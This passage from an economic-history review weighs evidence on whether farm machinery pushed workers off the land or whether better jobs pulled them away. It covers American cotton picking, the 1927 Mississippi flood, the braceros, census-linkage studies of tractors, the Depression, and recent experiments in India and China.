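| Direct estimate, allowing for unusual years | 65% | −4% |

The second row comes close to Peterson and Kislev's result, with pull about three times as strong as push. But the two causes together explain only about a third of the decline, which can't be seen from the 79 and 21 per cent because they add up to 100 by construction. The second row also assumes that yields don't affect a farmer's demand for workers, which is odd, because a heavier crop needs more picking. Another problem is that Peterson and Kislev's study period begins in 1930, eighteen years before the machine was sold commercially. They had to guess what machine picking would have cost by assuming that it moved in line with the cost of harvesting wheat.

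Grove and Heinicke's figures also have weaknesses. The minus signs mean that higher factory wages went with more hand picking, which makes little sense. Grove and Heinicke suspect that their method could not separate wages from yields, since the two rose together. The model behind the first row also implies that cheaper machines alone would have cut pickers' pay by 30 per cent a year, when the decline from all causes was under 3 per cent a year. Three of the four rows still show a large role for machines, which fits the regional costs. The size of the pull remains uncertain, and these data can only place it roughly between nothing and a quarter.

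Federal policy, as well as machines, pushed people out of cotton picking. A federal scheme called the Soil Bank paid farmers to plant grass instead of cotton in 1956, 1957, 1958 and 1964. In 1958 it took 4.9 million acres out of cotton, equal to 29 per cent of the cotton acreage planted in 1956. In the years when the scheme ran, hand picking fell by at least 14 per cent after allowing for other causes.

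The disagreement may be partly about dates. Grove and Heinicke suggest that Peterson and Kislev's result fits the 1940s better, when war industries drew people away and farmers were short of workers. The economic historian Gavin Wright likewise called the 1940s a decade of pull and the 1950s a decade of push.

### The flood of 1927

A disaster on the Mississippi allowed Hornbeck and Naidu to observe a case in which workers clearly left before the machines came.

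In 1927 the Mississippi River broke its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. Relief officials put many Black families into camps that white planters effectively controlled. Guards forced men to work and beat those who tried to leave, and planters could apply to have workers they claimed as theirs sent back. Many families went north instead.

Hornbeck and Naidu compared flooded counties with similar unflooded ones in the same states, 163 counties in all, from 1900 to 1970. By 1930 the Black share of the population had fallen by 14 percent in flooded counties relative to the others, and it never recovered. Linked census records for individuals also showed that Black residents of flooded counties were 13.9 percentage points more likely to have left their county during the 1920s, while white residents were no more likely to have done so.

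Machinery came later. In 1930 flooded counties had no more equipment, by value, than unflooded ones, but by 1940 they had substantially more. By then, the value of their crops per resident was also about 45 per cent higher relative to the unflooded counties. Their farms grew larger too, and farmers eventually bought more tractors.

The flooded counties' lead in machinery does not seem to have come simply from farmers buying new equipment to replace what the flood destroyed. That would have produced an immediate lead that faded as other counties replaced their own equipment, but the lead grew over several decades. Farmers also began by replacing the mules they had lost. Counties near other large Southern rivers, which had no such flood, showed no similar change. The results for the 1950s and 1960s are less secure because so much else was changing in the South by then.

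Land prices didn't jump after the flood, so planters apparently saw no profit in being forced to modernise. They had fought to keep their workers because cheap labour suited them better than machines did. In these counties, at least, some of the mechanisation happened because workers left, and a study that attributed every departure to the tractor would reverse cause and effect.

### Shutting out the braceros

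The end of the bracero programme, which brought seasonal workers from Mexico, let economists study another case in which workers left before farms mechanised, this time with wage records. The US government had run the programme since 1942 and ended it in December 1964, largely because it hoped farmers would then have to pay American workers more.

In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (2018), Clemens, Lewis and Postel tested whether removing the braceros raised farm wages. Almost half a million braceros came each year at the programme's height, but they were concentrated in a few states. The economists therefore compared wage growth before and after the change in two groups of states: those where braceros had made up more than a fifth of seasonal farm workers, and those that had used few or none. If removing the braceros had raised pay, wages should have grown faster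 in the states that lost the most workers.

Neither the wages nor the employment of American farm workers rose detectably more in those states. Growers switched to machines for crops that had them, such as tomatoes and cotton, and grew less of crops that didn't, such as asparagus and strawberries.

To see why, suppose that the factory opens in the invented county, but farmers can now also hire a machine that does one hand's work for $4.20 a day, so they will never pay a person more than that. The wage stops at $4.20 instead of rising to $5. Only 440 people still want farm work at that wage, and machines do the work of another 320. Almost half the hands have left for something better, yet farm pay has hardly risen.

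So the wage test can miss pull when a machine can do the work for slightly more than the going wage. A flat wage is weak evidence of push, although a falling one, as in cotton picking, still requires a drop in demand for labor. The machine also hurts the remaining workers without displacing them, because their wage would otherwise have risen from $4.20 to $5.

The comparison between states would understate any increase in wages if American farm workers moved to the states that had lost braceros, because that would have evened out wages across the country. But growers adopted machines quickly, which suggests that they had a cheaper option than raising pay.

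### What moving did for Black Southerners

About six million Black Americans left the South between 1910 and 1970 in the Great Migration. Not all of them came from farms, and Grove and Heinicke cite research by William Collins indicating that few moved straight from a farm to a factory.

In *Selection and Economic Gains in the Great Migration of African Americans* (2014), Collins and Wanamaker linked the records of more than 5,000 men between the 1910 and 1930 censuses to measure the gains from moving. The census did not yet ask about earnings, so they estimated each man's earnings from his occupation and where he lived. The men who went north had been doing slightly better than others before they left, but that explained only a small part of their later advantage. The gains from moving were large, and migration accounted for a substantial part of the narrowing of the economic gap between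 Black and white men in those years.

These men moved during and after the First World War, when Northern factories were short of workers. Their success is good evidence that moving could help people who were drawn by jobs, but much weaker evidence about a family that left the Delta in 1958 because nobody needed its labor any more, and arrived in a city where unskilled factory work was harder to get.

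Migration affected people's health as well as their pay. *The Impact of the Great Migration on Mortality of African Americans* (2015), by Black, Sanders and colleagues, studied people born in the Deep South in the early twentieth century. Healthier and more ambitious people may have been more likely to move, so simply comparing movers with stayers could mislead. Black and colleagues therefore used the railway as an instrumental variable, since people born in a town on a line found it easier to go north than people born some miles away. They found that moving shortened lives by raising the death rate in old age.

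The result is surprising because the migrants had escaped poverty and often danger. Part of the reason may be city habits such as smoking and drinking, which higher pay made affordable. The estimate is reliable only if railway towns didn't affect health in other ways. It also applies only to people who moved because a railway was close, and they may differ from those who would have moved anyway. Even if the estimate is right, the migrants didn't necessarily choose badly. People may reasonably accept a shorter life for better pay, the vote and schools for their children, though few of the migrants can have known they were making that trade.

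The people who stayed may have done worst. Grove and Heinicke point out that many displaced pickers probably either never left or drifted into small Southern towns, while those with the best prospects went north. The old cotton belt still has some of the deepest rural poverty in the country. But if the economic historians Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie are right, mechanization also had one large benefit, because it weakened the system that had kept people in field work. They argue that planters who no longer needed cheap field hands had less reason to block civil rights and federal welfare programmes.

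Congress doubled the money for agricultural research in 1946, and part of it went into mechanising cotton. Petitions for money to retrain or move the displaced workers failed.

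## What happened to farm workers and their children after the tractor arrived

Two doctoral dissertations use linked census data to track individual farm workers as machines spread. Eisner (2021), in *Essays on Labor and Employment in the Macroeconomy*, followed men in ten Midwestern states from 1910 to 1930 and 1940. French (2022), in *Essays in Labor Economics*, followed men across most of the rural United States from 1910 to 1920, and their sons to 1940. Both concluded that machinery hurt some of the men already working on farms. They disagree about whether those men stopped working and about how farm children fared.

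### Midwestern farm workers and farm boys

Productive farmers probably bought more tractors and also hired more people, which would hide any job losses. To avoid this problem, Eisner used the share of a county's farmland under small grains and hay in 1910 as an instrumental variable to predict how many tractors it would have later. Early tractors suited small grains better than row crops such as corn, which they couldn't weed. By one estimate from 1922, they could do 77 per cent of the tasks in growing small grains such as wheat and oats, but only 38 per cent for row crops. Gross (2017), in *Scale Versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, found that tractors spread through the Wheat Belt in the 1920s and the Corn Belt in the 1930s.

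She then compared men who had worked in farming in 1910 with men in the same county who had done other work. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected the whole county equally, such as a new railway. She also compared boys under 18 who lived on farms with other boys in the county.

The table shows her estimates for one extra tractor per 100 acres of farmland. Figures are in percentage points unless marked in dollars, and an asterisk means the estimate is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

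| Outcome, relative to others in the county | Farm workers, 1930 | Farm workers, 1940 | Farm boys, 1930 | Farm boys, 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In work | −15.7 | −3.9 | +8.0* | −0.7* |
| Out of the labour force | +19.0 | +4.4 | −2.5* | +0.5* |
| Working in farming | +1.0* | +6.3 | +38.3 | +33.1 |
| Working in manufacturing | −2.3 | −5.5 | +0.4* | −9.9 |
| Living in a different county | −1.0* | +0.4* | −7.7* | −7.7 |
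| Some high school | | −2.7* | | −14.6 |
| Yearly wage income | | −$185 | | −$428 |
| Over $50 of other income | | +6.8 | | +16.1 |

These effects look enormous because they are for an increase of one tractor per 100 acres, which would have put about three on the average American farm of 1960. In Eisner's data, a county with ten percentage points more of its land in small grains had only 0.026 more tractors per 100 acres by 1930 and 0.040 more by 1940. Multiplying the effect by the 1930 difference shows that about 4 in every thousand farm workers lost their jobs by 1930 because of those ten points of grain. In a county with fifty points more grain than another, only about 20 more in every thousand would have lost their jobs.

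Nearly all of the men who stopped working were not looking for a job, so they counted as out of the labour force rather than unemployed. Some may have retired, since a farmhand who was 45 in 1910 was 65 by 1930. They were no more likely than their neighbours to have moved to another county.

The effect on employment is much smaller in 1940. Eisner suggests that the damage may have spread across counties over the extra decade. The 1940 sample also leaves out everyone who died in the 1930s, and those were probably the older men the tractor had hurt most.

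Farm boys in tractor counties became much more likely to farm. Eisner thinks this happened because tractors changed the skills that farming required, and boys could learn the new skills more easily than men could. She found some support in interviews that the Minnesota Historical Society collected in the 1980s. One interviewee thought the young farmer was no better at farming than his father but "a lot better at playing the game". However, he was talking about cash-flow statements and marketing advisers, not about learning to drive a tractor.

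The census data contain no measure of farming skill, so they can't confirm this explanation. Land could explain the result just as well. A family that bought a tractor could farm more acres without hired help, which gave a son a better reason to stay. Eisner's estimates combine the sons of owners, tenants and hired men, so they don't show which of them stayed.

Despite this result, tractors appear to have moved people off farms overall. In an earlier draft, *Have Robots Taken All of Our Jobs Before?*, Eisner (2019) used county totals instead of individuals and estimated that for every farm resident exposed to tractors in 1910, 0.4 had moved off the farm by 1930 and 0.5 by 1940, while manufacturing gained 0.2 jobs. A boy raised on a farm could still be more likely than other boys to become a farmer, even while the number of farmers fell.

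### Eisner's doubts about her own results

Grain counties differed from other counties before the tractor arrived. In 1910 they had more farm residents per acre and more expensive land, and their farm population had been shrinking relative to that of other counties since 1900. Eisner adjusts for these differences, but their existence makes it more likely that the counties also differed in ways she couldn't measure.

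Eisner also compared the estimates from wheat, rye and hay separately. They should be roughly the same if these crops affect workers only through tractors. For most outcomes, including employment, the estimates clearly differed, though those for wages were more consistent across crops. She says the differences may mean that tractors affected workers differently from place to place, or that the instrument is not valid.

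A third test used men whose records were linked from 1900 to 1910, before tractors spread. It should have found no effects, but it found fairly large ones on employment and on leaving the labour force. Some of what Eisner attributes to the tractor may therefore have begun before it.

Falling grain prices may also explain some of the lost farm jobs. Prices soared during the First World War and fell sharply from 1920, so a wheat county would have lost farm jobs in the 1920s even if nobody there had bought a tractor. Eisner adjusts for land values in 1910 and for access to banks, but neither adjustment accounts for a crash that came ten years later. Tractors plausibly reduced employment, but the size of the loss is very uncertain.

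### Hired men and farmers, 1910 to 1920

French used the roughness of the land, instead of crops, to gauge how well tractors would work in each county. Tractors and wide implements worked badly on steep or broken ground, according to government surveys of farm equipment in the 1930s. He measured how much the land's height changes over about ten metres and averaged this over each county's most fertile land. He then compared farm workers in smoother and rougher counties of the same state, allowing for soil quality, warm days and the general hilliness of the area.

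He measures mechanisation by the growth in the value of all farm equipment per acre between 1910 and 1920, which covers much more than tractors. Many of the new machines were bigger versions of ploughs and harrows that farmers already used. On a sample of farms in 35 counties, the time needed to work an acre with the usual equipment fell from 8.7 hours in 1909 to 7.5 in 1919.

French's instrument passes some of the tests that Eisner's fails. The roughness of land had almost no relationship with farm productivity in 1900, but by 1920 rougher counties were clearly less productive, as one would expect if new machines suited smooth land. Office workers and labourers outside farming were no more likely to change jobs in smooth counties than in rough ones, so a general boom in smooth counties can't explain the results. The wartime boom in crop prices might still exaggerate farmers' gains in 1920,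 because it affected only farming and may have helped flat grain land most. It is less likely to explain why hired men left, since a boom should have made farmers want more of them.

The table shows the effect of raising equipment investment by one standard deviation, a typical difference between counties. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from French's figures.

| Work in 1910 | Left farming by 1920 | Effect of more investment | Range |
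|---|---|---|---|
| All farm workers | 31.7% | +3.8 points | −0.5 to +8.1 |
| Farmers and their families | 28.8% | +2.5 points | −2.0 to +6.9 |
| Hired labourers | 49.8% | +9.8 points | +0.3 to +19.4 |

The evidence of displacement is much stronger for hired men than for farmers. A farmer who buys a bigger plough can dismiss a labourer more easily than a family member. Even for hired men, the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to twice the estimate.

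By French's rough calculation, machinery accounted for at most 9 per cent of the moves out of farming in those ten years. That is about 3 in every 100 farm workers, or 150,000 of the 5.2 million men he could have studied. Most of the other men who moved presumably left for something better, which fits Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke's finding that pull was stronger than push before 1920. The calculation doesn't count boys who would have become farmhands and never got the chance.

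Hired men who left farming usually moved into better-paid work. Their new occupations paid an average of $1,046 a year, compared with $777 for everyone who had been a hired man in 1910. But those from counties with more new equipment took jobs that paid about 10 per cent less than the jobs other leavers found, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference. Among the men whom French could still find at work in 1940, the gap in actual wages was about a third, which is also not statistically significant by the usual standard.

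French found that displaced men's jobs paid less mostly because of where they worked, not because they took worse kinds of jobs. He first valued each job at what it paid in the man's own county. When he used national pay for the same occupation instead, nearly three-quarters of the gap disappeared. For example, a displaced farmhand and a man who left by choice might both have become warehouse labourers, but the displaced man worked in a county where warehouses paid less.

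French thinks displaced men competed for a limited number of local jobs and pushed down the pay. If so, they also lowered the pay of warehouse labourers who had never worked on a farm, a loss his comparison of farm workers misses. The displaced men were no more likely than others to leave their county or state. Bengtsson, van Maarseveen and Poignant (2022), in *The Effects of Worker Displacement During the Industrial Revolution*, found a similar loss among displaced Swedish ironworkers, who ended up in occupations paying around 10 per cent less than those of workers who kept their jobs. The ironworkers did move to other regions more often, which softened the loss.

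Men may also have earned less because farmers let the least capable workers go first. French found no difference in literacy between leavers from counties with more new equipment and those from counties with less. But literacy is a crude measure of capability, and we can learn little from it about who could handle a team of horses or who drank.

Farmers did better in counties with more investment. French took the value of what a county's farms produced, subtracted the cost of materials, land, buildings and equipment, and divided the rest by the number of people working on farms. One standard deviation more investment raised this figure by $222 in 1940, when the average was $598. The gain was almost the same when he kept the number of workers at its 1910 level, so it wasn't simply due to the least productive people leaving.

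This measure can't show how farmers and their hired men divided the gain. French attributes the gain to farmers because the later pay of men who had been hired labourers in 1910 barely rose. That inference is fair, but a county average is a poor guide to how a tenant fared if his landlord raised the rent.

### What the sons earned

French also traced boys who were 12 or younger in 1910 and compared their wages in 1940. The sons of farmers in counties with one standard deviation more investment earned about 17 per cent more. The comparison covers only sons who had left farming, because the census doesn't count farmers' incomes as wages.

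The sons of hired labourers earned about the same whether their county had invested a lot or a little. The evidence that displacement harmed children comes from the sons of all men who had left farming by 1920, including both farmers and hired men. In counties with more investment, these sons earned about 24 per cent less than their counterparts in counties with less. But most of their fathers had not lost their work to a machine, and the result is significant only at the 10 per cent level. It is consistent with lasting harm to some families, but it is much weaker evidence than the result for farmers' sons.

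The averages also don't show that sons from smoother counties were more likely to be either very poor or very well paid than sons from rougher ones, especially if their fathers had left farming. Some boys may have benefited from growing up in town, even if their fathers had to take badly paid work there.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Eisner | French |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Ten Midwestern states | Rural counties in most of the country |
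| Adults followed | 1910 to 1930 and 1940 | 1910 to 1920 |
| Machines | Tractors | All farm equipment |
| Comparison group | Non-farm people in the same county | Farm workers in rougher counties |
| Adults' employment | Fell | Did not change |
| Farm children | More likely to farm, with lower wages and less schooling | No more likely to farm; farmers' sons earned more |

For employment, the dates of the observations probably matter most. French found that about 95 per cent of his men were in work in 1920, at the end of a long boom, whatever their county had spent on machinery. Eisner's men were ten years older when she observed them in 1930, and the Depression had begun. *Structural Change and Internal Labor Migration* (2023) reports that mechanised farms shed workers during the Depression, so machines that did little harm in 1920 may have done more by 1930.

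The apparent conflict over children's earnings is largely a matter of what the census counted. Eisner's farm boys had $428 less in wages for each extra tractor per 100 acres, but they were also 33 points more likely to be in farming, and a farmer working for himself has no wage. French's farmers' sons in other work earned about $1,203 a year. If farming replaced jobs like those and brought no wages at all, wage income would fall by

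0.331 × $1,203 = $398

which is nearly all of the $428. Some of these men were hired hands who did receive wages, so the true share is lower. Still, Eisner's result tells us mainly that the boys became farmers, not that they became poor. She found them more likely to have other income, and she considers the effect on their welfare ambiguous.

The same reasoning explains only part of the $185 loss for grown men. If we assume the $1,046 that French's former labourers earned, the shift towards farming and the fall in employment would together account for about $107. The rest may be a real fall in pay.

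The findings on schooling are harder to reconcile. Eisner found that farm boys in tractor counties were less likely to reach high school, while French estimated that farmers' sons gained about half a year of education. The results may differ partly because Eisner compared farm boys with town boys, while French compared them with farmers' sons elsewhere. If tractors made a whole county richer and town families spent more of the gain on schooling, farm boys would fall behind town boys while moving ahead of farm boys elsewhere.

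Other research supports Eisner's division by age. *Occupational switching during the second industrial revolution* used linked census records for the late nineteenth century, when machines were reducing demand for middle-skilled factory workers. Older workers were more likely to switch to unskilled physical labour, while younger workers led the move into growing occupations. For farm workers, the father's position seems to have mattered as well as the son's age, because a boy whose family had land could benefit from the same machine that put hired men out of work.

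### Adding up the gains and losses

French's local comparisons can't show whether the country gained more than the losers lost, so he built a model of the whole economy. In the model, people work as farmers, farm labourers, skilled workers or unskilled workers. They switch occupations when another looks better, but lose some of their skills when they do. Children inherit part of their fathers' abilities and benefit from their fathers' incomes.

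French simulated 30,000 workers under 55 over 45 years, once with the new farm technology and once without it. Each worker had the same luck both times, so any difference came from the technology. He expressed each person's gain or loss as an amount of consumption.

In this model, mechanisation made 84 per cent of people better off and 16 per cent worse off. The losers lost about $11 for every $100 that the winners gained, so the winners could have fully compensated them and kept most of their gains.

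To reverse the result, each dollar lost would have to count about nine times as much as each dollar gained:

$100 ÷ $10.90 ≈ 9.2

Under logarithmic utility, a dollar counts nine times as much to someone with a ninth of the income. French's model assumes that money matters even more to the poor, so a dollar counts nine times as much to someone with a third of the income. On French's figures, former farm labourers were not that much poorer than farmers. Their later work paid about $777 a year on average, compared with $713 for former farmers. If the model is right about the size of the total, a reasonable concern for the poor wouldn't overturn it.

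French calls the losers "significantly affected", but his totals imply that the average loser lost only about half as much as the average winner gained. This is an average, so some losers may have lost nearly everything.

The result is less favourable for people who were already adults. Their losses were 18 per cent of their gains, so the losses would outweigh the gains if they were counted six times as heavily, but not if they were counted five times. Children bore a fifth of the losses, but the figures imply that they received about half of the gains. A boy who was eight in 1910 had no job to lose, and many of the painful moves were over by the time he started work.

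### How far to trust the verdict

French could link only 6 per cent of the men he wanted to study, and those men were not typical. Black men made up 16 per cent of those eligible but 9 per cent of those linked. For men who could not read and write, the shares were 12.5 and 7.4 per cent. Both groups had fewer other jobs open to them, so the sample probably understates the harm. Their underrepresentation would matter even more in a study of later decades, when machines reached the cotton fields.

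French's pay estimates are also weak. The census first asked about wages in 1940, so he had to value a man's job in 1920 by what the same occupation paid twenty years later, after the Depression. If warehouse wages had fallen further than carpenters' wages by then, his estimates of what displaced men earned when they left the farm would be wrong.

The model fits the evidence unevenly. It reproduces the extra departures of hired men, which French used to set the size of the technological change. But farmers earn 85 per cent as much as skilled workers in the model, compared with 46 per cent in the data. Experienced farm labourers earn hardly more than young ones in the model, although they earned far more in the data. The model's employment shares for skilled workers, unskilled workers and farmers add up to about 180 per cent, so they can't all be shares of one workforce.

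In the model, French had to raise labourers' productivity in the mechanised region about seventyfold to make enough of them leave. That number depends on the model's other assumptions and isn't directly comparable with hours per acre, but it is hard to reconcile with the survey in which the time per acre fell by about a seventh.

French's result also depends on his assumption that new technology makes farm labourers more productive, as a better drill would. Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish such tools from machines that take over a task, and a tractor did some of both. The model has no unemployment, and its machines cost nothing to buy because labour is the only input to production. These simplifications make mechanisation look better than it was. French points out that another simplification may understate the whole effect, because he treated the less mechanised half of the country as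 if it had no new technology.

Even if the true losses were twice as large as in the model and the true gains half as large, losses would still be only 44 per cent of gains. But the weight on losses needed to reverse the result would fall from nine to a little over two. Under the model's assumption about how much money matters to the poor, losses would carry that weight if the losers had about two-thirds of the winners' income.

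## Farm mechanisation when other jobs are scarce

The favourable estimates by French and by Steckel and White both depend on displaced workers having other work to go to.

Suppose a farmer pays a hired man $500 a year, then replaces him with a machine that does the same work and rents for $400 a year. If the man moves to a factory and produces goods worth $900 a year, the country gains $900 of goods and spends $400 on the machine, so it is $500 better off. If he finds no other work, the country spends $400 on the machine and gets the same crop as before, so it is $400 worse off. The farmer saves $100 either way, so he has the same reason to rent the machine.

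### Back to the land in the 1930s

The American farm population fell from 32 million in 1920 to 30.5 million in 1927, as people no longer needed on farms moved to towns. During the Depression, towns had few jobs, and the farm population grew by 2 million between 1930 and 1933, even though crop prices had collapsed.

In *Structural Change and Internal Labor Migration*, Boone and Wilse-Samson linked the records of 9.3 million men between the 1930 and 1940 censuses. The 1940 census also recorded where people had lived in 1935, so each man's location is known at three dates. Like French, they used the slope of the land to indicate how well it suited machines, and compared counties within the same state. The table shows how rural counties with land one standard deviation steeper differed between 1930 and 1935.

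| Outcome | Steeper counties, compared with smoother ones |
|---|---|
| Farms with at least one newcomer from a town | +1.5 percentage points |
| Farm population | +5% |
| Farm men who left the county | −1.9 percentage points |
| Farm men who moved off farms altogether | No clear difference |
| Hired farm workers in 1935 | No clear difference |

Men were more likely to leave farms in the smooth, mechanised counties, but no more likely to end up in a town or in a non-farm home elsewhere. Many went to other farms. Farmers in hilly counties hired no more workers than farmers elsewhere, so the people who arrived there mostly didn't come for wages. Families in those counties grew more vegetables to feed themselves. Boone and Wilse-Samson count this subsistence farming as a form of non-employment.

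The same hills had no such effect in the 1920s or the later 1930s. The land had not changed, so this is good evidence that the state of the wider economy mattered.

It is weaker evidence about tractors themselves. Farms on smooth land were also larger, hired more labour and sold more of what they grew, so falling prices would have hurt them more even without machines. The results hold after adjusting for weather, crops and New Deal farm payments, though adjusting for the payments shrinks some of them considerably. The linked records also contain errors. About 33 per cent of the men appear to have changed county between 1930 and 1935, but only 12 per cent between 1935 and 1940, when a single census supplies both addresses. That gap suggests perhaps a fifth of the links join two different men. The county figures for farm population and newcomers don't depend on linking, and they point in the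 same direction as the linked results.

Smooth land could have fed jobless families as well as hilly land could, so the difference seems to lie partly in who controlled the land. Areas with many tenant farms took in the fewest newcomers and lost the most farm people, while families who owned their farm homes were much less likely to leave. A laid-off machinist whose brother owned forty acres of hillside could at least eat, but he had nowhere to go where large commercial farms had replaced such holdings. Calculations of social savings leave out the value of that refuge.

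Black men relied on moving to farms more than white men did. Nearly 19 per cent of Black men who did not live on a farm in 1930 had moved to one by 1935, compared with 8 per cent of white men. Two-thirds of the Black Northerners who moved to farms went to the South, the region that many migrants had left.

### Did farm progress help cause the Depression?

These findings show that the Depression made displacement worse. *Sectoral Imbalances and Long Run Crises* (Delli Gatti, Gallegati, Joseph Stiglitz and colleagues, 2012) argues that rising farm productivity also helped cause the Depression.

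Their model first assumes that workers can move. In an invented example, a factory worker earns $10 a day, and moving to a factory costs a farm worker the equivalent of $2 a day, so farm workers stay only if they can earn $8. If each grows 8 bushels a day, a bushel sells for $1. Better methods then double each worker's harvest to 16 bushels. People don't want twice as much food, so some farm workers leave for factories, and the price settles at 50 cents a bushel. Those who remain still earn $8 a day, and everyone pays less for food.

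If nobody can leave farming, farmers have twice as much to sell and may have to cut the price to 40 cents to sell it all. Each worker then earns $6.40, a fifth less than before, because he has become more productive. He buys fewer factory goods, so factories dismiss workers, who in turn spend less on food.

Delli Gatti and colleagues argue that this happened after 1929. Gross farm income fell from $13.9 billion in 1929 to $6.4 billion in 1932. Farmers had most of their savings in land, houses and equipment, which had lost much of their value, so many couldn't afford to move. The cities had little work for them anyway. Farm people's share of the population fell by about five percentage points in the 1920s but by only 1.4 points in the 1930s.

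One objection is that cheaper food saves buyers as much as it takes from farmers, so total spending need not fall. Delli Gatti and colleagues reply that farmers were poorer and less able to borrow, so they had to cut their spending at once, while townspeople could wait before spending what they saved. That is plausible, but the effect may have been small. If farmers cut their spending by 90 cents for each dollar they lost, and townspeople spent 60 cents of each dollar they gained, the $7.5 billion fall in farm income would have reduced total spending by about $2.3 billion. National output fell by $45 billion in current dollars. Even if later rounds of job losses multiplied the first effect several times, most of the fall in output would need another explanation.

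The timing doesn't fit well either. American farmers produced only slightly more in 1932 than in 1929, yet the prices they received fell by 56 per cent, so a sudden jump in productivity can't explain the fall. Delli Gatti and colleagues suggest that farmers had been storing crops in the hope of better prices and then had to sell them, but the Depression may have caused much of the fall in prices rather than resulted from it.

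Federico (2005), in *Not Guilty?*, rejects this premise, finding that world agriculture in the 1920s suffered neither from overproduction nor from falling prices relative to other goods. American farmers' debts from the boom after the First World War did endanger rural banks, but he calls the link from those banks to the Depression "tenuous at best". Delli Gatti and colleagues point out that about two-thirds of the banks that failed between 1930 and 1932 were in places with fewer than 2,500 people, though this count doesn't show how much money the banks held.

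Boone and Wilse-Samson consider their results consistent with the theory, though Wilse-Samson had worked on it as a research assistant. Their evidence supports the theory's claim that farm workers had no better jobs to move to. It doesn't show that these trapped workers brought down the rest of the economy, and that larger claim remains unproven.

### Hired women and farm families in India

Recent experiments can isolate the effect of a machine far better than census records. In the southern Indian state of Telangana, hired women transplant rice seedlings by hand, crouching in mud for hours. A drum seeder, a cheap plastic device that a farmer rolls over a damp field, drops seed in rows and makes transplanting unnecessary.

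Brownstone (2025), in *Labor Market Effects of Agricultural Mechanization*, compared 342 villages. In 205 of them, chosen at random, the local government received drum seeders to rent out at 250 rupees a day, and state advisers trained farmers to use them. Only 2.5 per cent of the women worked outside their own village in the main season, so each village was nearly a separate labour market. Brownstone could therefore measure the seeders' effect on wages as well as on the farms that used them.

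| Measure | Result of offering drum seeders |
|---|---|
| Land sown with them, per village | 50 acres, compared with 14 |
| Farmers using them | 4%, compared with 1% |
| Hired women's days of work per acre | −7% |
| Pay for transplanting an acre | −6% |
| Farmers' total profits | +6% |

If both the work and the pay fell by these amounts, transplanters earned about 13 per cent less in total, which is a large effect for a device so few farmers used. Brownstone's explanation is that seedlings must be planted within a short period, so farmers bid against each other for workers on the busiest days. The farmers who switched tended to have more land, and once they stopped bidding, those peak wages became rarer. Farmers who never used a drum seeder also spent 7 per cent less on hired labour.

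The women didn't appear to find other work. Transplanters in the control villages wanted about four more days of government relief work per fortnight than they could get, and in the villages with seeders the shortfall was about two days greater. Brownstone estimates that the poorest fifth of households lost income and those with the most land gained the most.

Transplanting wages had risen by nearly 45 per cent after inflation in the previous ten years, as irrigation spread and farmers planted more rice, so the seeders undid only part of that rise. Transplanting also exposes women to snakes, mosquitoes and waterborne disease, and many might gladly give it up for another job with equal pay. But the study found no sign of such jobs. It covers only the first few seasons, in villages whose leaders had asked to take part.

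Farm families did better in a trial in neighbouring Karnataka. For *Mechanizing Agriculture*, Caunedo and Kala (2021) recruited about 7,100 farmers and held a lottery to give some of them vouchers for renting equipment. Most farmers rented machines to prepare the soil. The vouchers added about 1.4 hours of machine use per acre and changed how much different people worked over the season.

| Workers | Days per acre without a voucher | Change with a voucher |
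|---|---|---|
| Men of the family | 14.5 | −2.3 |
| Women of the family | 9.0 | −1.5 |
| Hired men | 27.8 | No clear change |
| Hired women | 38.0 | −4.4 |

Hired women lost the most days of paid work, although they had done little of what the machines took over. Thorough ploughing by machine leaves fewer weeds, which reduces the need for weeding, a job done largely by women.

Farm families could benefit from spending fewer days in the field. Men in the family usually supervised the hired workers, so hiring fewer workers meant less supervision. Families' non-farm income rose by 3.6 per cent, mainly because those that already had other work did more of it. Caunedo and Kala estimate that the vouchers improved farm households' welfare by the equivalent of a 7.6 per cent increase in consumption, with two-thirds of the gain coming from leisure. Other versions of their calculation give 5.5 and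 12 per cent.

None of these figures includes the losses of the hired women. A day without field work can give a farmer's wife more leisure, but it can also cost the woman he used to hire a day's pay. The lottery was among farmers within a village, so unlike Brownstone's experiment, it couldn't detect a fall in wages across the whole village.

### Men and women in rural China

China began subsidising farm machinery in 2004. By 2020 machines did over 70 per cent of the ploughing, sowing and harvesting of major crops, up from about a third. If mechanisation pushes people into better jobs, non-farm employment should have grown faster where farmers bought more tractors.

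Yao (2024), in *Agricultural Mechanization and Structural Transformation*, tested this with an instrumental variable. Each province sets its tractor subsidies by size. When a province raises its subsidies for small tractors, hilly cities, where farmers mostly use small tractors, benefit more than cities on the plains. A Chinese "city" in these data includes the surrounding countryside. Yao used these differences to estimate how tractor purchases affected non-farm jobs between 2015 and 2019.

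The average year's purchases reduced non-farm employment by an estimated 5,700 jobs per city, but the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 65,000 to a gain of 53,000. The average city had 372,000 such jobs, so this estimate can't rule out a substantial benefit. More precise methods also found no clear effect. However, the employment records leave out informal work, where many rural migrants find jobs. Manufacturing grew in the cities that received migrants from mechanising areas, but total non-farm employment there showed no clear increase.

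Yao then used a survey of individuals that covers informal work. Where farmers bought one more horsepower of tractors per hectare of farmland in a year, men under 61 were about 15 percentage points more likely to work in farming. Women under 61 were 19 points less likely to have a non-farm job and no more likely to farm, so more of them had left the labour force. Older women were 26 points less likely to do farm work.

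These results are associations, since this part of the study doesn't use the subsidies to isolate the effect of tractors. Most of the people surveyed were over 45, so the results provide little evidence about the young workers who are most likely to migrate. It is unclear whether the women were worse off. Some may have stopped work because the household had become richer, and others because men had taken over the machines and left the women with the housework. Yao cites a similar finding from India, where mechanised ploughing reduced women's farm work without increasing their work elsewhere.

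### What decides whether displaced workers gain

The United States offers the clearest contrast. About 700,000 more people moved to farms than left them between 1931 and 1934, whereas 6.4 million more left than arrived between 1942 and 1944. Machines were spreading in both periods, but during the war the army and the arms factories needed people. Delli Gatti and colleagues add that wartime training and savings, and then the GI Bill's benefits for returning soldiers, helped people who had left farms stay in industrial work after the war.

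Jobs elsewhere help only people who can take them. In Telangana, only about half of the women surveyed in the control villages said their husbands would let them work outside the village. In Brownstone's model, if women could move into other jobs more easily, the same cheap rental would spread almost three times as far, because wages would stay higher and more farmers would find the seeder worth renting. The productivity gain would rise from 5 to 19 per cent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the reasoning is sound.

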